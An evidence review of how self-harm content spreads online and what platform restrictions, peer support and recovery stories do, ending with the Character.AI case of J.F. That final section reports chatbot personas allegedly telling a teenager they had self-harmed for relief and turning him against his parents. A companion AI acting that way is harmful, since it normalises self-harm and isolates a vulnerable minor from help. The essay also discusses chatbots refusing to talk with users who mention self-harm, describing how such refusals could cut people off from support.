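People can be wrong about why they did something. They may attribute self-harm to a post they saw on a bad day when they would have self-harmed anyway, or they may not notice that a post affected them. Their answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded and who is sampled. For example, in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, 76.8% of respondents with a history of self-harm said that online content had led them to self-harm more severely.

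Selection also happens online. Young Australians who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm had about seven times the odds of having searched for content about them, compared with those who had not. Robinson and colleagues suggest that recommendation systems then show these users more of it, whether or not they search again. The people who see the most of this content may therefore be those who were already most at risk.

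People who posted about self-harm reported mixed effects. Of the 145 who had posted or created content about self-harm or suicide, 47 said that doing so had stopped them from harming themselves and 38 said that it had increased their desire to.

### Following viewers over time

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers* describes a study led by Florian Arendt, a health communication researcher at the University of Vienna. His team surveyed 729 American adults aged 18 to 29 in May 2018 and again a month later. In the first survey, 43% said they had seen self-harm on Instagram, and 80% of those had come across it by accident. Those who had seen it were more likely than the others to report self-harm in the second survey, even after the researchers controlled for earlier self-harm.

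This is stronger evidence than a single survey, because the exposure came before the outcome. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram*, a scoping review, scored the study ten out of ten for quality. But differences in distress could still explain the link. Two people with the same history of self-harm can differ in how distressed they are now, and the more distressed one may both see more of this content and be more likely to self-harm next month. The researchers also recruited people through gaming sites and told them that suicide was one subject of the survey, which may have attracted those with a personal interest in it. More than 80% of the participants were women.

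A 2023 review by Susi, Glover-Ford and colleagues, *Viewing self-harm images on the internet and social media platforms*, covered 15 studies of images and videos. All 15 found harmful effects, such as urges to self-harm or more serious self-harm, and nine also found protective ones, such as encouragement to recover. None established that the images caused these effects. Several of the harms, including comparing injuries and building an identity around self-harm, resemble the signs of normalization on message boards.

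Images may also affect people differently from words. In the Welsh interviews reported in *The influence of online images on self-harm*, people described physical reactions to pictures of self-harm. Findings about pictures may therefore not apply to written conversations.

### Three ways it might spread

Researchers have proposed several ways one person's self-harm could lead to another's. The most familiar is imitation. Long and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are most likely to copy someone they like, respect and identify with, which would give close friends more influence than strangers.

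Pitman's experiment is the closest to a test of imitation, but its stories also conveyed the friend's favourable view of self-harm. Participants' confidence may have fallen because the friend had self-harmed or because the friend seemed to think it acceptable. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare a story in which the friend regrets the self-harm with one in which the friend does not.

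A second possibility is a change in perceived norms, a person's beliefs about what others do and approve of. This comes closest to normalization. Someone may overestimate how many people self-harm, or come to think that people whose opinion matters would not mind. *The role of perceived social norms in non-suicidal self-injury and suicidality* (Dempsey, Fedorowicz and Wood, 2023) reviews 36 studies. Of these, 31 measured everything at one time, so they cannot show whether believing that self-harm is common leads people to self-harm or whether people who self-harm come to believe that others do it too. Many of the 36 studies asked about something other than these beliefs, such as how strongly men conformed to ideas of masculinity.

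Correcting mistaken beliefs about norms has reduced drinking and other risky behaviour, and Dempsey and colleagues considered whether it could also reduce self-harm. They warned that publicizing the true rate of self-harm might make it seem more common than people had thought, or leave those who do it feeling more ashamed.

Reinforcement is the third proposed mechanism. If self-harm brings sympathy, attention or a place in a group, a person has a reason to repeat it. Susi's review lists comments and shares among the responses that may encourage people to continue. Most of the studies in the review did not examine mechanisms. A direct test would have to vary the responses people receive after disclosing self-harm, which would be hard to do ethically.

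### Which of these need a human peer

Imitation does not require another person to be present, since Pitman's participants were alone with a few sentences on a screen. But they were thinking of real friends they had known for years, and an invented character might have had less effect, or none. A user who believes a chatbot's story about its past, or feels close to the character, would be in a position more like that of Pitman's participants.

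A chatbot is a single voice, so it has less power than a crowded forum to make self-harm look common, though it could still mislead a user by saying that most people their age self-harm. Being a single voice limits it less when it expresses approval of self-harm, because a person may value its opinion even though it has no experience of its own.

A chatbot can also reinforce self-harm by giving sympathy and attention each time a user mentions it. But it can't influence a user in every way that friends can. Long and colleagues describe a theory that teenagers become more like their friends to avoid conflict and rejection, and that pressure depends on a friend who might really leave. They also suggest that self-destructive behaviour may spread when friends spend a long time dwelling on their problems together, a habit that helps depressive symptoms pass between friends. They didn't record what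 the friends in their study said to each other, so the idea remains untested for self-harm. However, a chatbot that kept returning to a user's problems could take part in the same kind of conversation.

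## When shared experience helps: moderated peer support and recovery stories

Friends who self-harm can also help each other stop. One woman interviewed for *Young Australian Women’s Views on Peer Support for Self-Harm* said that when she and her friends were doing badly, they did not excuse harmful behaviour and expected better of one another.

Many mental health services now employ people with lived experience as peer support workers. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of online recorded recovery narratives* (Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 426 studies, which concluded that peer support work eases depression, builds confidence and supports recovery. The evidence on self-harm is much more limited.

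### What young women wanted from a peer

The Australian researchers interviewed 27 women aged 18 to 24 in late 2023. All had self-harmed, and 15 still did. The interviewers asked about seeking help in general, and the women brought up peer support themselves. Only nine had experienced it directly. The others described what they would have liked or how they imagined it, so the interviews are better evidence of what young women want from peer support than of its effects.

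The women valued being able to speak frankly without shocking anyone, and some said this eased their shame. One woman, who was wary of health professionals, had found it helpful to visit a walk-in crisis service staffed partly by peer workers. Another had felt most hopeful when she met adults who had been through the same thing and recovered. She had found such people hard to meet when she most needed them, and there may be few of them on a forum where most members still self-harm.

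One participant kept her self-harm secret for a long time, then confided in a friend who was also self-harming. The friend responded gently and asked whether she should tell their teacher, which led to further help. A newcomer to a message board might have received the same kindness but no offer to involve an adult.

Supporting a friend could be exhausting. One woman stayed up late messaging a partner to talk them out of self-harm, and her mental health suffered from the lost sleep. Others described online groups that romanticized self-harm or where members competed over who was suffering most. A participant who had used a community app at 12 said it did her more harm than good, because she took in what other users shared about their own self-harm. Several women wanted peer support to be better regulated.

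### What the review of peer support found

Abou Seif, Bastien and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness, acceptability and potential harms of peer support for self-harm*, looked for studies of peer support in voluntary organisations and on moderated online forums. They screened more than 26,000 records and found ten studies that qualified. Eight were about online support and two were about in-person groups. In every study, at least 80% of participants were female.

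Eight of the review's ten studies were qualitative, and all eight scored at least 8 out of 10 on a standard quality checklist. They are good evidence of how people experienced peer support. But none of the ten compared people who had peer support with people who did not, so the review could not show whether peer support reduces self-harm.

Members of the in-person groups found the support more genuine than what they got from professionals, family or friends, and many said they self-harmed less after joining. In the online studies that collected data on this, between 41% and 50% of participants said they self-harmed less because of the group. The 41% comes from Murray and Fox's survey, in which 46% reported no change.

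The review's definition of moderation was broad enough to include Reddit, Instagram and Twitter. Its evidence therefore overlaps with the research on self-harm message boards and can't show that moderation caused the benefits. Some of what users valued would also worry a clinician. In one study, users counted advice on hiding self-harm as a benefit. In Murray and Fox's survey, 12 of 74 participants said they had visited the group to trigger their own urge to self-harm.

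That urge was also the risk the ten studies reported most often. A distressing story or image could trigger it, and so could the wish to belong. Some members felt they had to post increasingly extreme material to prove they still needed help. Members also risked relying on the group and avoiding professional help, although others said the group had encouraged them to seek it. People giving support could become overwhelmed, especially if they did not know how to help.

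Abou Seif and colleagues recommend that every online group have moderators, preferably including mental health professionals, and that moderators have their own support outside the group. Some of the studies added that moderators who have self-harmed should be well established in recovery. Members should have other sources of help, and the group should direct them to offline services. These precautions are sensible, but they were suggested by participants and researchers, and nobody had tested them in a trial.

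Peers are not always young people's first choice. Abou Seif and colleagues describe an Australian survey that asked 457 young people who had self-injured what kinds of online help they would like. The most popular answer was instant messaging with a professional.

### Following the users of a peer-support app

*Examining the Relationship Between the Use of a Mobile Peer-Support App* (Kruzan, Whitlock and Bazarova, 2021) studied TalkLife, a free app on which young people with mental health problems support one another. When software detected that a user had posted about self-injury, the app invited that user to answer a short weekly survey about how they were coping. The final sample of 268 people, aged 13 to 38, completed 697 surveys between October 2018 and January 2019. The researchers compared their answers with records of what they had done on the app in the week before each survey.

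The more people posted, commented and reacted to others, the less likely they were to report thoughts of self-injury. Each one-unit rise on a logarithmic scale of activity was associated with 36% lower odds (odds ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.90). The paper's abstract reports a stronger association, with an odds ratio of 0.25, which does not match its results table. More active users also had weaker intentions to self-injure, but activity did not predict whether they self-injured or how well they could resist the urge.

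Posts that carried a trigger warning showed the opposite pattern. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of such posts was associated with about five times the odds of self-injury, though the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 23.05). The posts may have been a sign of a crisis rather than its cause. The survey and the app records covered the same week, so nobody can tell whether a person posted before or after self-injuring.

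People who clicked through more warnings to read other users' posts reported stronger intentions to self-injure and a greater ability to resist. Kruzan and colleagues suggest that some people with a strong urge to self-injure may look at such posts to discourage themselves from doing it.

The results are preliminary. The team began each analysis with 31 variables and dropped those that did not help predict the outcome, which can produce chance findings. Selection could also explain why more active users had fewer thoughts of self-injury. Still, the study gives no sign that taking part in a peer-support app generally goes with more self-injury.

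### Recorded stories of recovery

Organisers can check a recorded story before anyone else hears it, which they cannot do with a live conversation. The Narrative Experiences Online (NEON) programme in England built a web application with 659 recorded accounts of recovery from mental health problems. Its designers expected people to connect with a story by comparing themselves with the narrator, learning from the narrator or feeling empathy, according to *Pragmatic, feasibility randomized controlled trial of a recorded mental health recovery narrative*. They also recognised that people might copy a narrator's helpful or harmful behaviour.

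Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues tested the collection on 1,023 adults who had mental health problems but no recent psychosis. They gave about half of the participants access immediately and made the rest wait a year. At the end of the year, the group with access scored 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale of quality of life (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.26). That group also reported a stronger sense of meaning in life, but no more hope than the other group.

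The gain in quality of life was small and uncertain. More than half of the group with access did not complete the final quality-of-life questionnaire. The result would no longer have been statistically significant if their scores had been just over 1% lower than those of the people who completed it.

Participants gave 1,559 ratings of how a story had left them feeling. They felt more hopeful in 46% of these ratings, no different in 43% and less hopeful in 11%. One person had a serious adverse event after a story caused substantial distress, and stopped using the site.

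In the 2024 trial, Slade and colleagues tested the same collection with 739 adults who had experienced psychosis. After a year, quality of life did not differ significantly between participants given the collection and the control group. Those who found at least one story hopeful did better than the control group, but people who were already improving may have been more likely to find a story hopeful.

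The NEON trials provide little direct evidence about self-harm. In the larger trial, the team checked whether the effect differed by gender, ethnicity or past use of specialist services, but not by history of self-harm. Users could also hide any story that mentioned self-harm, so some of those most affected by the subject may never have seen one.

### Stories of coping with suicidal thoughts

Trials with suicidal people have mostly used stories from newspapers, television or online videos. Researchers call the protective effect of such stories the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to kill himself when three boys remind him of another way out. Its harmful counterpart is the Werther effect, a rise in suicides after sensational reports of a suicide.

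*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled individual data from randomized trials in Austria and Australia. The main analysis covered six trials of personal stories and 569 participants who were vulnerable to suicide, usually meaning they had scored above the middle of their sample on a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Participants who read or watched a story of coping had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards than those given unrelated material (a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39).

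When the team included everyone in the six trials, vulnerable or not, the difference shrank to 0.06 and was no longer significant. The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help. The trials followed people for four weeks at most, and members of the review team had run all of them. None of the stories described a suicide or a suicide attempt in detail, so the results are not evidence that stories with such detail are safe.

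Niederkrotenthaler and Till had earlier tested coping stories on people at higher risk in *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation* (2019). According to the National Elf Service, a website that summarizes mental health research, they divided 266 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or attempts into three groups. One group read an article about someone who had been suicidal, another read a similar article featuring a mental health expert, and the third read something unrelated. People who had recently attempted suicide appeared to benefit from a coping story, and the articles did not increase short-term risk on average.

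Teenagers may benefit too. Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 299 people aged 14 to 19 to watch either a video of a boy describing how he had got help for suicidal thoughts or an unrelated video (*Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*). *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* reports that those who watched the boy had fewer suicidal thoughts and became more willing to seek help. It also describes a trial of videos in which lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people talked about overcoming difficulties. Those videos slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among transgender and nonbinary viewers.

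These trials are the strongest evidence that hearing from someone with lived experience can help. But they measured suicidal thoughts, and a story that eases those might not reduce self-harm. They also don't show how much the storyteller's experience matters. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added stories told by professionals and other peers, the estimated benefit fell from 0.22 to 0.13. This hints that first-hand accounts work better, but it isn't a direct comparison. The trials in the review also compared the stories with unrelated material, not with invented stories, so the benefit might not depend on the story being true.

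### What an AI persona could copy

Supervised peer workers have training, which members of a pro-self-harm forum usually lack. The Australian researchers suggest teaching peer moderators about self-harm, early signs of distress, personal boundaries and when to involve a clinical service. Developers can train a model to follow similar guidance, and a chatbot will not burn out from hearing about users' distress. But it may not follow the guidance consistently. Lu and colleagues found that models moved away from their usual assistant character in therapy-like conversations, where the training would matter most. A peer worker can also discuss a difficult conversation with a supervisor. A company could have staff review its chatbot's conversations, but a user who asks an assistant to play a friend probably hasn't arranged for anyone to do so.

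A persona can be designed with recovery as its aim, as RecoveryTeller was for eating disorders. A character written for romance or role-play may have no such aim, and may go along with whatever the user wants to talk about. The Australian woman got hope from meeting recovered adults because they were proof that people like her get better. Even a persona designed for recovery cannot offer that kind of hope, because its own recovery is invented, though a chatbot could truthfully tell her about real people who had recovered.

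Rules about describing methods in detail are easier to apply to a chatbot than to a forum, because a company can check a chatbot's reply before the user sees it, whereas a forum moderator may delete a dangerous post only after other members have read it. These rules matter because news stories that describe suicide methods can increase suicides, as Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) note in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*. But a filter for methods would miss a gentle message that treats self-harm as a reasonable way to cope.

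In a crisis, a peer worker at a walk-in centre can stay with someone, call a colleague or arrange urgent care. A chatbot can give the user a helpline number and encourage them to call. To do more, it would need a link to people who can respond, such as trained staff or a parent the user has agreed to involve. Moderators of online forums have some of the same difficulty because they may not know who or where a member is.

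An AI persona cannot have a real past, so there is nothing to check when it claims one. An organisation that employs a peer worker can interview her, ask for references and judge whether she is well enough to support others. Members of an anonymous forum can't make these checks, which may be why those on the Swedish site spent so much effort exposing "posers". Researchers have begun to test how people respond when a chatbot discloses a past, but even if they respond well, that past is still untrue. Some readers care that a story is about a real person. In *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India*, participants said it helped to read about real people who had overcome suicidal thoughts.

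Software can still share real people's experiences with someone who needs them. The NEON site had a button that matched users to a story based on their profiles and their ratings of earlier stories. A chatbot could similarly pass on a recorded account from a person who had agreed to share it, and say whose it was.

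## What happened when self-harm content and forums were restricted

Large social media companies tightened their rules on self-harm after big communities had formed around it. The best-known changes came in 2019, after the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, in November 2017. She had seen a great deal of content about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and other sites. Her father, Ian Russell, spoke about this publicly in January 2019, and a coroner concluded in 2022 that the content had contributed to her death.

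In February 2019 Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm, even when people posted them to describe their own difficulties. Users could keep other pictures, such as those showing healed scars, on their own pages, but Instagram would no longer show them in search results or recommend them. The company said that removing them entirely might isolate people in distress. In October it extended the ban to drawings, memes and other fictional depictions.

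Many other platforms introduced measures that year, including blurred images, content warnings, tools for reporting posts and links to sources of help. Earlier controls had been patchy. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (2021), a review of 19 studies, describes an analysis of 100 popular YouTube videos about self-harm, of which 80 were open to a general audience and 58 carried no warning. The review also found that potentially harmful content was concentrated on platforms with little moderation, anonymous accounts and easy image searches. It recommended that researchers evaluate the new restrictions, which companies had introduced without evaluating them.

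Restrictions may reduce how much self-harm content people see without reducing self-harm. Members of a restricted community may move elsewhere, which researchers call displacement, or lose support they had relied on.

### Whether people saw less of it

In spring 2022, researchers at Swansea University surveyed 5,294 social media users about the 2019 changes. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (2026), they reported that 34.9% said the restrictions had changed what they saw, and 9.9% said the restrictions had changed what they posted. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether the restrictions made social media safer, with 49.8% saying they did and 50.2% saying they did not.

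The team also interviewed 17 people, who disagreed in much the same way. One said that anyone who wanted self-harm content now had to look hard for it, while another thought it had become easier to find.

These answers depend on memories of a change three years earlier. About 61% of the respondents were 16 or 17 in 2022, so they were about 13 or 14 when Instagram changed its rules, and many would have had little experience of the old ones. The team also excluded anyone who had never seen self-harm content online, so the survey would have missed any teenagers whom the restrictions had kept from ever seeing it.

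Blurring a picture is probably less effective than removing it. More than 90% of respondents said they would be likely or very likely to click on a blurred or censored post. If a warning mentioned self-harm specifically, 35% said they would be less likely to look and 36% said they would be more likely. Respondents were predicting their own behavior, but their answers agree with a meta-analysis cited by the Swansea team, which found that content warnings rarely lead people to avoid the content.

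Recommendation systems also matter because many people see self-harm content without looking for it. In the Swansea survey, 82.9% of respondents had seen self-harm content they had not searched for, and 73% had seen a censored post on a page of recommendations. Removing such posts from recommendations could protect people who would never have searched for them, whereas people who are shown a blurred post may still be tempted to click on it.

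The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 has required platforms to protect children from harmful content since 25 July 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, surveyed children a few months before that date and again a few months after it. *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) reports that 30% of 11-to-17-year-olds in the first survey and 31% in the second recalled seeing the most harmful kinds of content in the previous four weeks. This legal category includes pornography as well as content that promotes self-harm, so the total could hide a change specific to self-harm.

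The average also combines platforms with different trends. Among children who recalled the most harmful kinds of content, the share who had seen it on TikTok rose from 35% to 42%, while the share who had seen it on YouTube fell from 32% to 25%. Fewer children said that something online had upset them (24%, down from 29%). More of those who had seen harmful content told an adult about it (15%, up from 10%), a benefit that exposure counts don't measure.

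A narrower survey also found little change. The Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a charity that campaigns for stronger regulation and was set up by Molly Russell's family and friends, reports that 34% of children had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the past week. The figure was 37% a year earlier, before the duties took effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to a briefing by the Molly Rose Foundation (2026), the second survey covered 1,825 pupils aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026. A different research company conducted the first survey, so small differences between the results may reflect the companies' methods.

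At a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing on 3 November, transcribed in *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair cited a recent Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties began. She asked whether the Act could still achieve its original aims.

### Whether there was less self-harm

Seeing less self-harm content would reduce self-harm only if the content had been causing some of it. Two surveys give very different impressions of how often it does. Among people with a history of self-harm, 76.8% of respondents in the Swansea survey blamed online content for more severe self-harm, while 16.9% in the earlier Australian survey said it had led them to self-harm at all.

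The difference in wording is unlikely to explain the gap. The Swansea question asked about self-harm becoming more severe, which is a narrower outcome than self-harming at all, so one might expect it to produce the lower figure. The fact that 95% of the Swansea respondents had self-harmed is not enough to explain the gap either, since both percentages exclude people who had not.

The two teams surveyed very different people. The Swansea team recruited through a register for research on self-harm and through social media. Its respondents had an average age of 19, and fewer than 5% were men or boys. People whose self-harm had worsened after seeing content online had a strong reason to answer the long, unpaid questionnaire. The Australian survey covered the wider population aged 15 and over, including many older adults.

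Age can explain only part of the gap. If 10% of the older Australians had said yes, the fourfold odds would put those aged 15 to 25 at about 31%, well short of 76.8%. The rest probably comes from differences in who volunteered, so neither figure should be read as the share of all young people who self-harm for whom online content has made things worse.

Even with a perfect sample, the Swansea survey could not have measured the effect of the restrictions, because the team asked about self-harm only once, in 2022, and did not compare its frequency before and after 2019. More than half of respondents said the content's effect depended on how they felt when they saw it, so removing a given post might protect a person on some days but not others.

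Hospital records offer a better test. The 2021 review describes a Canadian study that found no significant change in emergency department visits related to suicide and self-harm among 11-to-17-year-olds in Ontario after wide publicity about a teenager's death and a video she had made. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which involves estimating the trend before an event and checking whether later figures depart from it. The same method could be used to study the effect of a platform's rule change, ideally by comparing its users with those of a platform that didn't change its rules.

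Such a comparison would be difficult because many platforms acted in the same year, young people use several at once, and hospital records miss most self-harm. But without some measure of behaviour over time, a company that reports removing more posts may still not know whether any user is safer.

### What people lost when posts disappeared

The clearest result of the Swansea survey was that people's feelings about having a platform censor or remove their posts depended heavily on what the posts contained.

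| Reason the platform acted | Share of respondents who had experienced this | Share of those who called it harmful or extremely harmful | Share who called it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| Visible healed scars | 21% | 90% | 1% |
| Posts about recovery, awareness or positive mental health | 21% | 87% | 3% |

About 90% of people whose posts with visible healed scars were removed found the removal harmful, although the paper's abstract gives that figure for removed content in general. About a third of those who had lost a post because of self-harm content said the removal was neither helpful nor harmful.

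Instagram had said it wanted to leave up posts about recovery and healed scars. The survey covered several platforms and did not separate removal from blurring, so it cannot show that Instagram broke its own rule. It suggests that moderators or automated systems often failed to distinguish posts that promote self-harm from posts in which people have scars or talk about getting better. The Swansea team cites an earlier analysis of Twitter posts that also found recovery stories censored while some harmful content stayed up.

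Only people who had posted gave these ratings. A picture can upset some readers even when the person who shared it meant no harm, and those readers might have been glad it was removed. To weigh the loss to posters against the benefit to readers, a researcher would need to ask both groups about the same posts.

Some of the harm seems avoidable. Nearly 85% of respondents wanted to be able to keep a removed post for themselves while the platform hid it from everyone else. This would protect readers as well as deleting the post would, and users who keep a diary online would not lose it. Among people whose accounts had been suspended over self-harm content, 76% found the suspension harmful, and only 34% had received a clear explanation.

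People had mixed feelings about the communities. One interviewee who had run a recovery account said it made them feel less alone, but also kept illness at the centre of their identity and made them competitive about getting worse. Researchers found the same kinds of talk on message boards. Closing such an account could remove both the companionship and the competition, and it is hard to know in advance which loss will matter more.

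Links to professional help only partly replace what people lose. About a third of respondents had contacted one of the services a platform suggested, but more than half felt the services were not relevant to them. Some UK interviewees had seen American phone numbers. About 80% of survey respondents would have been more likely to accept help by text or online message than through a telephone helpline.

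Users also relied on one another to notice when somebody was in trouble. Nearly 59% had reported another person's post for self-harm or suicide content. Some interviewees preferred to contact the person directly. One thought a message from a friend would usually help more than an automatic one, though she had not always known what to write.

### Where communities went

Years before the 2019 changes, Instagram had blocked searches for some hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders, and put warnings on others. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that many users began to spell the restricted hashtags differently, and that the altered spellings became more elaborate over time. Participation and support for eating disorders were 15 to 30%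 higher in the groups that used the altered spellings, and their posts contained more references to self-harm.

The study is good evidence that blocking a list of words does not close a community, but weaker evidence that it makes individual members worse. The community may have seemed more extreme after the ban because the people who learned the new spellings were the most committed from the start, while others drifted away. The study followed the altered tags, so it shows what the remaining members did but little about anyone who stopped posting.

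Moderators had a similar problem with self-harm. The 2021 review describes research by Moreno and colleagues on ambiguous Instagram tags, whose meaning was clear only to people who knew the community. Only a third of the relevant tags triggered a warning. One tag had about 900,000 search results at the first count and 1.5 million at the second. The growth may have been unrelated to restrictions, but it shows how large a community can become under a label outsiders would not recognize.

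Censoring whole websites can change how communities connect with one another. *Online Networks of Eating-Disorder Websites* (Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro, 2013) mapped the links between French-language sites about eating disorders. Under pressure from censorship, sites closed and reappeared elsewhere, and the people who wrote them regrouped in tighter clusters with fewer outside connections. The researchers argued that this would make members harder for health services to reach. However, websites open and close for many reasons, and the study had no similar uncensored network for comparison.

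Research on Reddit is more encouraging. In 2015 the site closed several of its communities, called subreddits, for harassment. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied two of them, one that attacked fat people and one that was racist. More of their members left Reddit than would have been expected without the bans. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the subreddits they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

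Members who leave a restricted forum may recreate its problems elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two other Reddit communities to websites their members had set up. Both became smaller and attracted fewer newcomers after the move. In one, a group of Donald Trump supporters, members' language also showed more signs of hostility and radicalization.

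If a forum of 1,000 people closed and 300 of them moved to a site with no moderators, far fewer people would see the harmful messages, and newcomers would be less likely to find them. But the 300 might be in more danger than before. A regulator who counted only traffic would call the closure a success, while a charity that worked with the 300 might reasonably disagree.

Lower activity is a much poorer sign of success for a self-harm community than for a hateful one. Someone who stops posting abuse has probably lost little worth preserving, but a person who stops posting about self-harm may have recovered, or may no longer have anyone to talk to about it.

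### The British case against a suicide forum

Ofcom's first investigation into a service under the Online Safety Act concerned an online suicide forum. The forum has reportedly been linked to more than 130 deaths in the United Kingdom, a figure Ofcom attributes to the Molly Rose Foundation, and several coroners have mentioned the forum in their reports. This does not establish how many of those people would have lived without it. The content went well beyond normalization. Ofcom found instructional material about suicide, some of which had been on the site for years and some of which the provider had promoted.

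Ofcom opened its investigation into an online suicide forum on 9 April 2025 (*Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum*, 2025). The forum's US-based provider repeatedly argued that British rules did not apply to it, but on 1 July 2025 it began to block visitors from the United Kingdom. Ofcom kept the case open to check that the block worked. In November the charity Samaritans supplied evidence that people in the UK could still access the forum, and Ofcom made the investigation a priority.

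Ofcom issued a provisional decision on 27 February 2026 and a final one on 13 May. It found that the provider had failed to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, or remove it quickly. Ofcom fined the provider £950,000, calling the breaches serious and deliberate (Ofcom, 2026). It gave the provider ten working days to comply and began preparing to ask a court to make internet companies block the site.

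Ofcom never made that application. The provider tightened its block, and on 20 July 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced that the vast majority of people in the United Kingdom could no longer use the forum. A court can order internet companies to block a site only while the provider is still breaking the law, and Ofcom had found no further change it could require without affecting users in other countries. Ofcom concluded that it had no legal routes left. The provider had missed the 12 June deadline to pay the fine, but non-payment is not enough to justify a court-ordered block.

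*UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that campaigners condemned the outcome. Ofcom promised to keep checking the block and to pursue the unpaid fine. It was also working with the government on possible changes to its powers. Major search engines had removed links to the forum, which may help people who would have come across it while looking for support.

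More than 15 months passed between the opening of the case and the July announcement. The case greatly reduced access to the forum for most people in the United Kingdom, but the forum remained open to the rest of the world. It is unknown whether the reduced access prevented deaths, and Ofcom did not report where former users had gone or what support they had found.

Computer Weekly's *Self-harm and cyberflashing added to online safety offences list* (2026) reports that the government has added encouraging serious self-harm to the Act's priority offences, so services must include it in their risk assessments. Self-harm itself is not the offence, and the law may not cover a member who kindly tells a newcomer, without urging her to do anything, that hurting oneself is just part of life. Such replies were one of the ways message boards made self-harm seem ordinary.

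### What carries over to a private chat

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. In Ofcom's earlier research, 11% of the 8-to-17-year-olds who used AI had used it as a friend or someone to talk to.

Platform moderators remove posts mainly to protect other people who might read them. A private chat has no other readers, so deleting a user's description of her own self-harm would protect nobody else, and the Swansea findings suggest that it could hurt her. The case for restricting content therefore applies to the chatbot's replies, but hardly at all to what the user writes.

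A keyword filter on those replies would have the same weakness as Instagram's tag lists, because users and models can both refer to self-harm indirectly. The filter would need to judge the meaning of the whole exchange. A warning before a harmful reply would probably achieve little, given how many people say they would click through one.

Developers can also remove harmful material from a model's training text. This would restrict what the chatbot learns, but would not by itself determine how it answers a user who brings up self-harm.

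Restricting what chatbots can discuss carries almost the same risk of cutting people off from support as restricting posts on platforms. If a user writes that she has gone a month without harming herself and the chatbot refuses to continue because she mentioned self-harm, her experience is much like that of someone whose recovery post was taken down. A better rule would let the chatbot welcome her progress, decline to discuss methods, and suggest a service that operates in her country and accepts text messages.

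Chatbot users may find it easier than forum members to move elsewhere after a restriction. When a forum closes, its members must find one another again, and the Reddit communities shrank when they moved. A person who talks only to a chatbot can ask another company's product to play the same character, or run a freely available model on a home computer. Attachment to a particular character might keep some users from switching, but strict rules at one company could still send the most distressed users to a less careful one, so industry-wide rules are likely to work better.

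Outside scrutiny carries over least well to chatbots. Samaritans could look at the suicide forum and tell Ofcom what it found, and social media users reported worrying posts or wrote to the person who posted them. Unless a chatbot user shows the conversation to someone, only the company can find out that a character has begun to treat self-harm as normal, and it has to protect the user's privacy while doing so.

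## The Character.AI persona that told a teenager it had harmed itself

One private conversation of this kind came to light because a mother in Texas searched her son's phone. In December 2024 she sued Character Technologies, its founders, and Google on behalf of the boy, whom court papers call J.F. Character Technologies runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), filed in federal court (No. 2:24-cv-01014). The complaint is one side's account, and no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused J.F.'s harm.

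Character.AI lets people chat with characters that the company or other users have made, including versions of celebrities and cartoon figures. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a later lawsuit, puts monthly users at more than 20 million.

### What J.F.'s mother alleges

J.F., who is autistic, was 15 when he downloaded the app in about April 2023. Apple's store rated it for ages 12 and over, so the parental controls on his phone did not block it, and his parents did not know he had it. They did not allow social media and limited his free screen time to two hours a day. His mother, A.F., describes him as a kind boy who struggled at school just before the Covid pandemic and then thrived when the family switched to homeschooling.

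A.F. alleges that shortly after J.F. began using the app, he almost stopped talking, hid in his room, lost weight and had panic attacks. He became severely anxious and depressed for the first time, and flew into rages when his parents cut his screen time further. They took him to a psychologist and other therapists, but nobody could explain the change.

A.F. searched the phone in September 2023 and found no answers. When she took it again in late October, J.F. attacked her. About a week later, she found a message in which he tried to persuade a younger sibling to download Character.AI. She opened the app and found his chats, and she also found photographs of his self-inflicted injuries. When she asked about them, he said the app had told him how to self-harm.

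### What the characters wrote

According to the Texas complaint, a character called Shonie brought up self-harm without J.F. asking about it. Shonie, which often told J.F. how much it adored him, wrote that it had hurt itself when it was sad and that this had brought brief relief. It said it was confiding in him out of love and was afraid he would not love it back if he knew.

A different character blamed J.F.'s parents for his self-harm. He once wrote that he planned to show them his injuries so they could help him. The character he was talking to replied that they did not sound like people who would care, and he agreed.

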